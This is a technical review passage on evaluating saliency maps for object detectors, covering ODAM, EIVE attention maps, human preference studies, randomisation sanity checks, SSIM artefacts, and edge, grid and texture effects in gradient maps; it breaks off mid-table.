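Grad-CAM: H_ij = Σ_k w_k A_ijk, where w_k is the average of ∂Y/∂A_ijk over all positions

ODAM: H_ij = Σ_k w_ijk A_ijk, where w_ijk is ∂Y/∂A_ijk after local smoothing

ODAM then sets negative values to zero. Take a single feature map with four cells in a row and people in the second and fourth cells. The target is the score in the second cell:

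| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1 |
| ODAM without smoothing | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The smoothing reduces noise but can spread weight from one object to its neighbour. Suppose it gives half of each weight to the original cell and a quarter to the cell on either side. If the other person stood in cell 3 instead of cell 4, ODAM would give 2.5 to the target and 1 to the neighbour. *ODAM* reports this kind of leakage in crowded scenes.

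To reduce them, Zhao and Chan add two terms to the detector's training. One rewards similar maps for boxes on the same object, and the other rewards different maps for boxes on different objects. This changes the detector, so the cleaner maps explain the new detector and can't show how the original one told the two people apart.

They also use the maps to remove duplicate detections. They keep two heavily overlapping boxes if the maps differ greatly, but delete a box with less overlap if its map closely matches that of a stronger detection. In a crowd, this can separate two people whose boxes nearly coincide. Here a map's location adds to the box by identifying which object the detector found, but it doesn't explain why the detector assigned the class.

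ODAM is also fast. One map takes about 2 milliseconds, while D-RISE with 5,000 masks takes about three minutes per image on the same type of detector.

### Attention maps in detection transformers

Detection transformers offer another way to get a separate map for each object. In a step called cross-attention, each object query assigns weights to positions in the encoded image and collects information according to those weights. *EIVE* (June 2026) turns these weights into a saliency map without computing gradients. It finds the query that best matches the target's class and box, then combines that query's weights from all six decoder layers, favouring positions that receive weight in several layers.

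The paper compares EIVE with other methods on COCO, using five detection transformers. The pointing-game scores are:

| Detector | Grad-CAM | ODAM | D-RISE | EIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.135 | 0.598 | 0.593 | 0.848 |
| Conditional DETR | 0.187 | 0.774 | 0.735 | 0.887 |
| DAB-DETR | 0.157 | 0.683 | 0.717 | 0.905 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.201 | 0.751 | 0.690 | 0.996 |
| DINO | 0.210 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.726 |

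EIVE leads on four of the five detectors but falls well behind ODAM on DINO, the most accurate one. EIVE took 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per object, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 for ODAM and 18 to 56 for D-RISE.

Marking the centre of the predicted box is a strong baseline here as well. The paper evaluates only correctly classified detections with an IoU above 0.5, so if the annotated regions are boxes, this baseline would score 1.000 for all five detectors.

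A second measure, the energy pointing game, gives the share of a map's total saliency that lies on the object. On DETR, EIVE scored 0.774, ODAM 0.257 and D-RISE 0.094, although ODAM and D-RISE had nearly the same score in the ordinary pointing game. One likely reason for D-RISE's low score is that it gives a pixel some credit whenever a detection survives with that pixel visible, even if the pixel is irrelevant. Adding a constant to every pixel doesn't change their ranking but lowers the energy score, so this measure partly reflects how a method sets its zero point.

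A compact attention map is also less directly linked to the pixels than it looks. Its weights apply to encoded features, and the transformer's encoder has already mixed information from across the image into each position. For example, a query could attend to a feature on a sink that contains information about the tap. The attention map would highlight the sink, but hiding the tap could still change the detection.

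Like Zhao and Chan, the EIVE team trained detectors to produce more concentrated maps by rewarding attention near the annotated box. For Deformable DETR with 512-pixel images, the energy score rose from 0.726 to 0.923 and average precision from 0.356 to 0.371. The gain in precision suggests that the constraint helped the detector. The higher energy score is weaker evidence that the maps are better explanations, because the training rewarded almost exactly what the score measures.

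### Stories about errors

People often use saliency maps to explain mistakes. The EIVE paper shows cases in which DETR drew an accurate box around a person but labelled it "bed". The attention maps for these errors covered pillows and quilts, while those for correct detections stayed mainly on the person. The paper concludes that the bedding misled the detector, but the maps would look the same if the query already favoured "bed" and gathered information from the bedding as a result.

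Petsiuk and colleagues give a similar explanation for why a detector labelled a television as a microwave. They compared the D-RISE maps for the two labels and attributed the error to the surroundings. This explanation has a firmer basis than one drawn from an attention map because D-RISE changes the image and records the effect. Still, a direct test would be to place the same television in different surroundings and check whether the label changes.

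### Which maps people prefer

Padmanabhan and colleagues asked 52 people, including researchers, students, engineers and office secretaries, to judge DExT's maps. Each person answered seven questions, each showing two maps of the same detection, made by different methods for the same target. The researchers called the methods "Robot A" and "Robot B" to hide their names. Participants rated A against B on a five-point scale from "much better" to "much worse", and the researchers turned the answers into rankings with the Elo system from chess.

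People preferred smoothed guided backpropagation for SSD and EfficientDet-D0, and smoothed integrated gradients for Faster R-CNN. These two methods ranked first and second across all three detectors. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so smoothed guided backpropagation was in effect SmoothGrad for that detector.

The study collected few answers for the number of comparisons it covered. It had 364 answers for three detectors and six possible pairs of methods, or about 20 per pair on each detector, and those 20 were spread over class maps and four kinds of coordinate map. The overall preference for smoothed maps is therefore more credible than the exact ranking of the methods for any one detector.

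In three further questions, participants chose which display best summarised all the detections in an image. Convex polygons received 89 of the 156 answers, or 57%, and 18 answers rejected all four displays. (The paper refers to "89 users", but only 52 people took part.) Most of the rejections were for images with more than nine detections or more than three overlapping ones.

These preferences measure how readable the maps are, and are only weak evidence of how faithful they are. Participants saw the photograph, the detection and two maps, but nothing that showed how the detector had used the pixels. The instructions also suggested what a good map looks like. They included a map that highlighted only the detected bowl, and described another as "highly noisy" because it highlighted pixels outside the detected person. For box coordinates, they presented a map that highlighted the area near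 the matching edge as a good one.

Someone who follows these instructions would mark down a map that highlights ski poles, even if the detector uses the poles to detect skis. Guided backpropagation on SSD may benefit from the same bias, because a clean partial copy of the photograph looks meaningful even if it hardly depends on the class.

Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that people's choices may not match the true importance of the pixels. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had already warned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that judging maps only by eye can mislead.

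Petsiuk and colleagues tested whether people prefer the saliency maps of a more accurate detector. They chose 242 objects that both YOLOv3 and YOLOv3-Tiny, a smaller and less accurate version, had detected correctly. For each object, five people compared the D-RISE maps from the two detectors. They preferred the YOLOv3 map in 50.2% of the answers and the YOLOv3-Tiny map in 27.4%. The maps therefore carried some information about the quality of the detectors, even though both had detected the objects correctly.

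This still doesn't show that people understood either detector. Better detectors may produce tidier maps, and people may like tidy maps. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest larger studies of how useful maps are to people. One such study could show people a map and ask whether the detector would still find the skis without the poles, then remove the poles from the image and compare people's answers with the detector's output.

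## Whether the maps depend on the trained weights

People can't easily tell by eye how much of a map comes from the photograph and how much from the detector's training. A randomisation test destroys what the network has learned and checks whether the map changes. A map that stays the same can't explain anything the network learned. In an example from Adebayo and colleagues, someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random and retrains the network. If the map stays the same, it doesn't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

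A map that changes when the weights change proves much less than one that stays the same, because it may still explain nothing. For example, a method could use the weights only to seed a random number generator and draw a map of pure noise. That map would change completely whenever the weights did.

### Randomising a classifier

Adebayo and colleagues used three tests of whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In cascading randomisation, they replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, from the last to the first, and computed a new map at each stage. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. Finally, they trained a new network on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones.

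The main network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, whose weights were randomised in 17 blocks. The experiments also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The label test used only these small networks, trained to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels.

They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels from most to least salient, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness and pattern in small windows, and the fourth compares the directions of local edges. Identical maps score 1 on all four. To check the scale, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and every average score was within 0.002 of zero.

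| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Changes | Changes substantially |
| SmoothGrad | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Breaks up into separate patches |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, object stays visible | Signs change, object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | No visible change | Changes, but still covers most of the digit |

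In one medical example, guided maps from a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones were virtually indistinguishable from maps from the same network with random weights. The maps look alike because guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image, as Nie and colleagues proved. They also found, however, that the trained filters of VGG-16 remove some of the background, so training does affect the maps in some networks.

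SmoothGrad passes the weight-randomization test, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that its map becomes a noisy picture of the photograph's edges rather than pure noise.

Whether integrated gradients passes depends on the signs. Take three pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and two linear networks, a trained one with weights (1, −1, 1) and a random one with weights (−1, 1, 1). With a black baseline, each score is the brightness times the weight:

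- trained network: (0.9, −0.5, 0.1)
- random network: (−0.9, 0.5, 0.1)

If two maps differ only in sign, their absolute values are identical and have a rank correlation of 1. If the signs are kept, the order of the pixels is reversed and the correlation is −1. In Inception v3, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird in the photograph remained visible in the map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also attributes the similarity to multiplication by the input.

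The measures also give different results for Grad-CAM. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided maps did. Adebayo and colleagues still class Grad-CAM as passing and guided backpropagation as failing, so the verdicts rest partly on judgement.

### Three detectors and four methods

Padmanabhan and colleagues extended these tests to Faster R-CNN, EfficientDet-D0 and SSD512, a version of SSD for larger images. All three had been trained on COCO. For each detector, they used guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and smoothed versions of both. They randomised the weights in steps, starting with the last layers, until all the weights were random.

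They ran the test on 15 randomly chosen COCO images. For the class maps, they measured the SSIM between the trained and the randomised detector. They also inspected the maps by eye and scored what most of the 15 detections showed on six criteria:

| The random detector's map ... | Score if so |
|---|---|
| looks like the output of an edge detector | −1 |
| highlights only the object of interest | −1 |
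| highlights more than one object | +1 |
| has a different texture from the trained map | +1 |
| contains artefacts such as a checkerboard or parallel lines | −1 |
| has a different range of values before rescaling | +1 |

The total scores were:

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Smoothed guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Smoothed integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
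| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The scoring rule can give a total of 7 from six one-point criteria because it adds an extra point if the method scores on any criterion. The rule reverses the sign in the negative cases, so a method earns a point for showing a desirable feature or avoiding an undesirable one. Six good results give 6 + 1 = 7, five good and one bad give 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, and three of each give 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. On this reading, SSD512 differs from EfficientDet-D0 on one criterion, and Faster R-CNN with guided backpropagation does badly on half of them.

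Some of these points are easy to get. For example, halving every weight in a network's last layer halves the gradient at every pixel, which changes the range of values but not the pattern. The second and third criteria are almost opposites, so one observation can count twice. The random EfficientDet-D0's maps were pure noise and highlighted no particular object, but their score of 7 means that they also received the point for highlighting more than one object.

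Padmanabhan and colleagues draw conflicting conclusions. They state that all the methods pass, because the highlighted pixels, the texture and the SSIM changed. But where they show Faster R-CNN's maps from smoothed guided backpropagation, they write that the detector fails, and they describe SSD's maps as insensitive to the weights. Their scoring rule allows both verdicts because a point on any one criterion counts as a pass, so a guided map that kept its pattern but doubled in intensity would pass.

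### What a repeated grid does to SSIM

Faster R-CNN's guided maps had a relatively high SSIM between the trained and the random detector. Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute this to a checkerboard pattern that appears in both maps, even though the brightest part of the pattern moves. The formula for SSIM shows how this can happen. For the same small window in maps A and B, it is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

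where μ is the average saliency in the window, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ small constants.

Suppose the pixels in a window alternate between 0 and 1 in the trained map, and between 0 and 0.5 at the same positions in the random map. If we ignore the constants, both factors are 0.8 and the SSIM is 0.64, even though the random map has half as much saliency there. The bright region can therefore move while the score stays fairly high, as long as the checkerboards in the two maps stay aligned. If one checkerboard shifted by one square, the covariance and the score would both become negative.

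The grid can also keep the SSIM high when the rest of the map changes completely. If two maps have equal averages, an identical grid accounts for 80% of the variance in each, and everything else is unrelated, their SSIM is about 0.8. So a high score for Faster R-CNN doesn't prove that its maps highlight the same parts of the object before and after randomisation. The grid itself can't be evidence of learning, because it also appears with random weights.

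Empty areas also raise the score, because two blank windows have an SSIM of exactly 1. If only a quarter of the image feeds into an SSD anchor's grid cell, the blank remainder of the map contributes 0.75 to the average SSIM. Comparing the maps only within the region that can affect the target would avoid this.

### The detector or the method

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that an explanation's success depends more on the detector than on the saliency method, and the average scores seem to support them. EfficientDet-D0 averages 7, SSD512 5 and Faster R-CNN 3, while the averages for the methods range only from 4.3 for the two guided methods to 5.7 for the two based on integrated gradients.

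But guided backpropagation is the same as the plain gradient in EfficientDet-D0, so that row is no evidence of how the guided rule behaves. Without it, SSD512 averages 5 and Faster R-CNN 3, while integrated gradients averages 5 and guided backpropagation 3, so the detector and the method each make a difference of 2 points. Within Faster R-CNN, changing the method moves the score by 4 points, as much as the difference between the best and worst detector averages when EfficientDet-D0 is included.

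EfficientDet-D0's lead is also hard to attribute to its design, because the study tests only one network of each kind. Padmanabhan and colleagues call EfficientDet-D0 the most interpretable of the three, but the scores mostly reflect how its maps look after randomisation, and noise in the random detector's map doesn't make the trained detector's map meaningful. Their narrower recommendation to run the test for each combination of detector and method has better support, since Faster R-CNN's guided maps and integrated-gradients maps scored so differently.

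This comparison is also harder for a two-stage detector, because randomizing the first stage's weights changes the proposals, and the "same" output may then refer to a different part of the image. Keeping the proposal fixed would avoid this, but it would test only the second stage.

### Random labels for marine debris

For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues used SSD with a VGG16 backbone and the sonar images of marine debris, because training on COCO would have taken much longer. They gave the objects random class labels, added random noise to the box coordinates, and trained the detector until its average precision on the training images reached 80%. They compared its maps with those of a detector trained on the correct labels.

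The class maps differed greatly in intensity, which is weak evidence of sensitivity for the same reason as in the weight test. Sensitivity also varied between classes, so Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend testing each class separately.

A detector trained on shuffled class labels may still learn to find debris without learning what kind it is, because even a noisy box around a chain carries some information about where the chain is. If the detector's map highlights the chain, the map may be correct. Moving the boxes to random places in the image would test position more cleanly. The study also ran the label test only on SSD, so the high scores for EfficientDet-D0 come only from the test with random weights.

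Other detector studies have used the weight test as a brief check. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* shows one example for the original detection transformer, where the paper's gradient-free method highlighted uninformative patches after the weights were randomized. A single example can reveal an obvious failure, but it isn't enough to estimate how often a method fails.

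### When a random network highlights the right object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a method can fail these tests because of the images used. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network and a trained one both respond to the digit. Similar maps may then be correct for both networks, and the similarity is no reason to reject the method.

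They designed tasks in which the trained network should use only part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, if any, each to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and both maps differed from a random network's map.

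They then placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label was always the object from a fixed group of five classes, which included espresso, so the network had to ignore the baboon. After fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation map highlighted the espresso, while the maps from a random network and from one without the fine-tuning covered both photographs. Plain gradient maps showed the same pattern.

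These examples show that guided maps can depend on training. They don't show that the maps explain a choice between classes, because fine-tuning may have taught the convolutional filters to suppress baboons regardless of which class the map is computed for. Computing the "banana" map for the same espresso image would test this. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, changing the class left the guided map almost the same.

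COCO photographs usually contain several objects, so the objection is weaker for the detector study. It still applies to a close-up of a single cat, where both a trained and a random detector have little else to respond to. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method must depend on the model it explains, but they worry that, on well-chosen tasks, so many methods meet this condition that it no longer helps to choose between them.

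### Noise as an advantage

The formula for SSIM also favours noisy methods. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, so the second factor in the formula is also near zero. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that, among maps whose expected covariance is zero or positive, the expected score is lowest when that covariance is zero. A method can therefore improve its result by adding noise unrelated to the network. Plain gradients of deep ReLU networks already resemble noise, which gives them an advantage over guided backpropagation.

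The same advantage may have helped EfficientDet-D0, whose random maps were pure noise. Guided backpropagation in Faster R-CNN was at a disadvantage because its fixed grid raised the SSIM.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) measured how much noise matters in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by averaging each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. Averaging raised the SSIM of the gradient and SmoothGrad considerably and hardly affected guided backpropagation. Noise accounts for part of the difference between methods, but most of it remained after averaging, when the largest gap had shrunk only from 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18.

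They also proposed a test that doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's values into bins and computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. The score is the relative increase after randomising the whole network:

q = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of Adebayo and colleagues' result. This supports guided backpropagation less than it seems to. The histogram ignores where the values are, so the maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) have the same entropy, and a complete change of position would not affect the score. And if a random network recovers more of the photograph than a trained one, as Nie and colleagues found in VGG-16, the guided map gains background detail and its entropy may rise. Guided backpropagation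 would then score highly because it recovers the photograph, which is the behaviour that makes it suspect.

Hedström and colleagues also checked how consistently the original test and their two variants score methods when the images or weights change slightly or drastically. The results ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect. The variants usually did better than the original, but not always by a significant margin.

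### What survives in the lower layers

Randomising a network from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If these layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, no later layer can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank whether the later layers' weights are trained or random. Binder and colleagues therefore argue that the maps from before and after randomisation should share some structure, and that a method can make them completely different only by being less faithful.

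Strong activations also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives input from two groups of equal size, one ten times as strong as the other. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, if the strong group raises the neuron's value, the chance that the weak group raises it more is only about 3%. Regions that strongly activate the trained layers will therefore usually dominate the output of the random layers above them. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its class logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones.

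*Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) tests a transformer-based 3D object detector. Its saliency maps were meaningless when all the weights were random. With a trained backbone and a random transformer, the maps were very noisy but still highlighted some relevant objects. A saliency map can therefore highlight an object because of what the backbone learned, even when the part that produces the boxes and classes is untrained.

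Randomising the whole network removes this objection, so it does not apply to Padmanabhan and colleagues' visual scores, which use fully random detectors. Their SSIM results at intermediate stages are harder to interpret. But full randomisation can stop a network from responding to its input. In *Playing the network backward*, a 2026 comparison of explanation methods, a fully random ResNet-50 no longer responded when regions of the image were hidden, and the paper counts the resulting blank maps as having zero similarity to the originals. A blank map is correct for such a network, but almost any method that tests the network's response will produce one.

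Binder and colleagues found a further reason not to rank methods by the randomisation test. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image, one after another, and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, despite its poor results under randomisation. These findings are compatible because a map that partially copies the photograph can still locate the object, and blurring the object lowers the probability of its class, even if the method would produce the same map for every other class.

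### One map, several verdicts

The result of a weight-randomisation test still depends a lot on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and tested SplitLRP, a method that uses a modified backward rule. The maps seemed unchanged by rank correlation (about 1.00) and by the edge-direction measure (about 0.99), but their SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56.

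*qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares methods on 28 images after randomising a whole vision transformer. Among them is RISE, the masking method for classifiers on which D-RISE is based:

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

RISE's maps hardly changed by cosine similarity but changed completely by the other two measures, since unrelated maps would share about 10% of their top tenth by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading for a map with a large constant part. For example, the maps (11, 10, 10) and (10, 10, 11) have a cosine similarity of 0.997, although the most salient pixel has moved from one end to the other. Integrated gradients changed more than RISE by cosine similarity but kept more of its top pixels, so which method looks more sensitive depends on the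 measure.

How to compare a detector's maps should depend on how people will use them. If people will look at the brightest regions, the overlap of those regions matters most. If they will read red and blue as evidence for and against a class, the comparison has to keep the sign of each value.

### What a pass or a failure justifies

If a map stays similar after the detector's weights are randomised, that is a good reason not to use it to explain what the detector learned, as long as the test randomised the whole network, the image contained several objects, and the similarity didn't come from blank areas. The result applies only to the detector, method and target score tested. A map that fails the test may still locate the object and, as Adebayo and colleagues also accept, may show something about the architecture.

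Passing the randomisation test shows only that some weights affect the map in some way. A noise generator seeded with the weights would pass, yet *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, classes the test as a measure of fidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the test as necessary but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues would use it only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass. By that standard nearly every method passes, including guided backpropagation, since all the methods that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree.

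Saliency methods that fail the sanity checks can also pass after a small modification. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies such methods by comparing the gradients of all the class logits and setting some pixels to zero. This may be a real improvement, because comparing classes adds information that a single logit lacks, but passing the checks isn't enough to establish that. The paper calls for subtler tests that disrupt the network less.

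Petsiuk and colleagues' coloured dots would make such a test possible for detectors. One could train two detectors on the same photographs, adding a dot beside every fire hydrant in only one training set, and then show both detectors the same hydrant with a dot. If moving the dot changes only the output of the detector trained with dots, a useful map should highlight the dot for that detector and not for the other. Both networks would be competent detectors, and the experimenter would know in advance how their maps should differ.

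## Edges and textures in the maps

A saliency map for a detected dog might show fine lines along the dog's outline and across its fur. The method may have copied these lines from the photograph, the network's layers may have added a pattern that appears in the gradient of any image, or the detector may use the outline or the fur to recognise dogs. These possibilities can look alike on a map, and more than one can be true of the same map, so telling them apart takes experiments.

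### Edges from the photograph

An edge filter marks where brightness changes sharply in an image, without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three photographs with saliency maps from Inception v3 and found that some of the maps were strikingly similar to it. Maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar as measured by SSIM, and they also changed least when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Multiplying a photograph by its edge map, pixel by pixel, also produced an image that looked like a saliency map.

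They conclude that saliency methods mostly use the edges in an image. The maps' resemblance to the output of an edge filter doesn't prove this alone, because a network that recognises birds by their outlines should also produce a map full of edges. Their warning about confirmation bias is better supported. Someone who sees a neatly outlined bird may take the outline as the reason for the label "bird", although an edge filter would have drawn it too.

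Guided backpropagation reproduces edges because it partly recovers the image, and integrated gradients does so because it multiplies by the input. The plain gradient can pick them up in another way, which Adebayo and colleagues derive from a very small network. It slides one filter w of 3 by 3 pixels over a greyscale image x, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

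Each pixel contributes to nine filter positions. Its gradient is the sum of the filter weights applied to it at the positions where the ReLU is active. The photograph therefore affects the gradient only by determining which ReLUs are active. In a uniform region, the ReLUs are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant, while near an edge some of them may switch.

A one-dimensional version shows the effect. The filter (1, 1, −1) adds each pixel to its left neighbour and subtracts its right neighbour. The image has a single step in brightness and continues unchanged at both ends:

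| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Filter output before the ReLU | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the ReLU at pixel 4 is inactive, because its input, 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.8, is negative. This removes its contributions of 1, 1 and −1 to the gradients at pixels 3, 4 and 5, which change from 1 to 0, 0 and 2. The gradient is 1 at every other pixel, on both the dark and bright sides.

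This map correctly shows sensitivity, since brightening pixel 5 raises the output twice as fast as brightening pixel 7. But it isn't evidence that the network learned anything, because nobody trained the filter. The edge also appears in the map only if the step is large enough and runs in the right direction. With a step from 0.2 up to 0.3, or from 0.8 down to 0.2, every ReLU stays active and the map is uniform.

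Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that deeper networks behave similarly. Their small network sums all its outputs with equal weight. But the random network that Nie and colleagues studied had final weights with mixed signs, and its plain gradient looked like noise instead of edges.

Among detectors, SSD behaves most like an edge filter. Padmanabhan and colleagues report that, as they randomised more of SSD's weights, its smoothed guided backpropagation maps sharply outlined parts of the scene other than the detected person. They judged this by eye, but it fits the recovery theory's prediction for a network with ReLUs.

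### Grids from the network's layers

Most convolutional detectors shrink their feature maps by moving some filters more than one pixel at a time. The distance a filter moves is called its stride. A filter three pixels wide with a stride of 2 covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall into two windows but pixel 4 into only one, so if the filter's weights are all 1 and the network adds up the outputs, the gradient alternates between 2 and 1. In two dimensions, the same arrangement produces a grid of ones, twos and fours. A one-by-one filter with a stride of 2 skips three of every four positions, so no gradient reaches them through that layer.

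Max-pooling has a similar effect because it sends the whole backward signal to the position of the largest value in each window. If a signal of 1 arrives at a 2-by-2 window, that position receives 1 and the other three receive 0. Average pooling would give all four positions 0.25.

Two-stage detectors add another possible source when they crop the features inside a proposal and resample them to a fixed size. Suppose a proposal covers 28 by 28 feature positions and the detector samples it at a 7 by 7 grid of points, blending the four nearest positions at each point. The samples use at most 14 of the 28 rows and 14 of the 28 columns, so at least three quarters of the positions receive no gradient from the second stage.

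Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much fine detail the gradient contains at each layer of a ResNet50 classifier. The amount jumped at each max-pooling step, where a checkerboard also became visible. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so training can't be the cause. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the fine detail in the gradient. They found the same pattern in VGG16.

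The checkerboard in Faster R-CNN's maps also seems to come from the architecture, because it remains when the weights are random, but Padmanabhan and colleagues do not identify the layer responsible. Max-pooling alone probably does not cause it, because their SSD has a VGG16 backbone with max-pooling and its maps show no checkerboard. Unlike their SSD, their Faster R-CNN crops proposals and has a ResNet101 backbone, a type of network that uses one-pixel filters with a stride of 2.

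The grid's spacing and movement could help show whether strides or cropping caused it. A grid caused by strides has a fixed spacing in pixels and stays in place when the photograph shifts by one pixel. A grid caused by cropping should be coarser for a larger proposal on the same feature map, and should move with the proposal.

### Filtering out the fine detail

Muzellec and colleagues remove the fine detail with a method called FORGrad. It applies a low-pass filter, which keeps broad patches and discards rapid changes from pixel to pixel. For each combination of network and saliency method, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest faithfulness score on 1,280 images. The score is the result of an insertion test minus that of a deletion test, which restore or remove pixels in order of their saliency. On another 1,280 images, the scores for ResNet50 were:

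| Method | Original | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |

RISE, which uses no gradients, scored 0.41, so filtering closed much of the gap with almost no extra computation. But filtering hardly changed a second measure, which compares the total saliency of random sets of pixels with the effect of removing them. For the plain gradient, the score fell from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues explain this by showing that the second measure gives higher scores to maps with fine detail, even random ones. The methods that had failed the randomisation test still failed it after filtering.

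They conclude that the discarded detail is noise, because the filtered gradient predicted small changes in the network's output almost as well as the full gradient did. How far this holds depends on how the image changes. Suppose the gradient of four neighbouring pixels is (3, 1, 3, 1) and filtering turns it into (2, 2, 2, 2). If all four pixels become brighter by 0.1, both versions predict an increase of 0.8. If only the first and third do, the full gradient predicts 0.6 and the filtered one 0.4. The full gradient is right in both cases, because a grid caused by strides is part of the network's real sensitivity, even though it is unrelated to dogs.

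Measurements by Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that some of the fine detail reflects the function the network has learned, rather than pooling and strides.

A filtered map is thus reasonable for finding the region that matters, but it is poorly suited to showing whether a detector uses fur. In one of Muzellec and colleagues' examples, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, that removes any pattern with stripes less than about 22 pixels apart, whether it comes from a pooling layer or from the dog's fur.

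### Whether networks rely on texture

If a network recognises objects by their surfaces, its saliency map should contain fine detail. The best-known evidence that networks do this is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to create pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Classifiers shown these pictures tended to choose the texture's class, while people tended to choose the shape's. The study had 97 observers and 48,560 trials.

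The same ResNet-50 design learned to rely on shape when trained on stylised images, whose textures no longer matched the objects. Object detection also improved, which suggests that a backbone trained this way helps a detector, but the improvement doesn't measure how much an ordinary detector relies on texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge the test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture's class fills more of the image than the shape's class. The transferred patterns also carry colours and pieces of outline. The people in the original study answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

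*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the objection about the background. Removing the background texture raised the networks' shape scores, although the objects' shapes stayed the same. The paper also argues that a ResNet50 trained on stylised images still bases its decisions on small, texture-rich patches. That argument relies on an attribution map, so the doubts about other finely detailed maps apply to it too.

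Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicting cues and weakened one cue at a time. They cut each image into a grid of 3 by 3 patches and shuffled them to disrupt its global shape, or 6 by 6 patches to disrupt local shape as well. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges. For colour, they converted the images to greyscale. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

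| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
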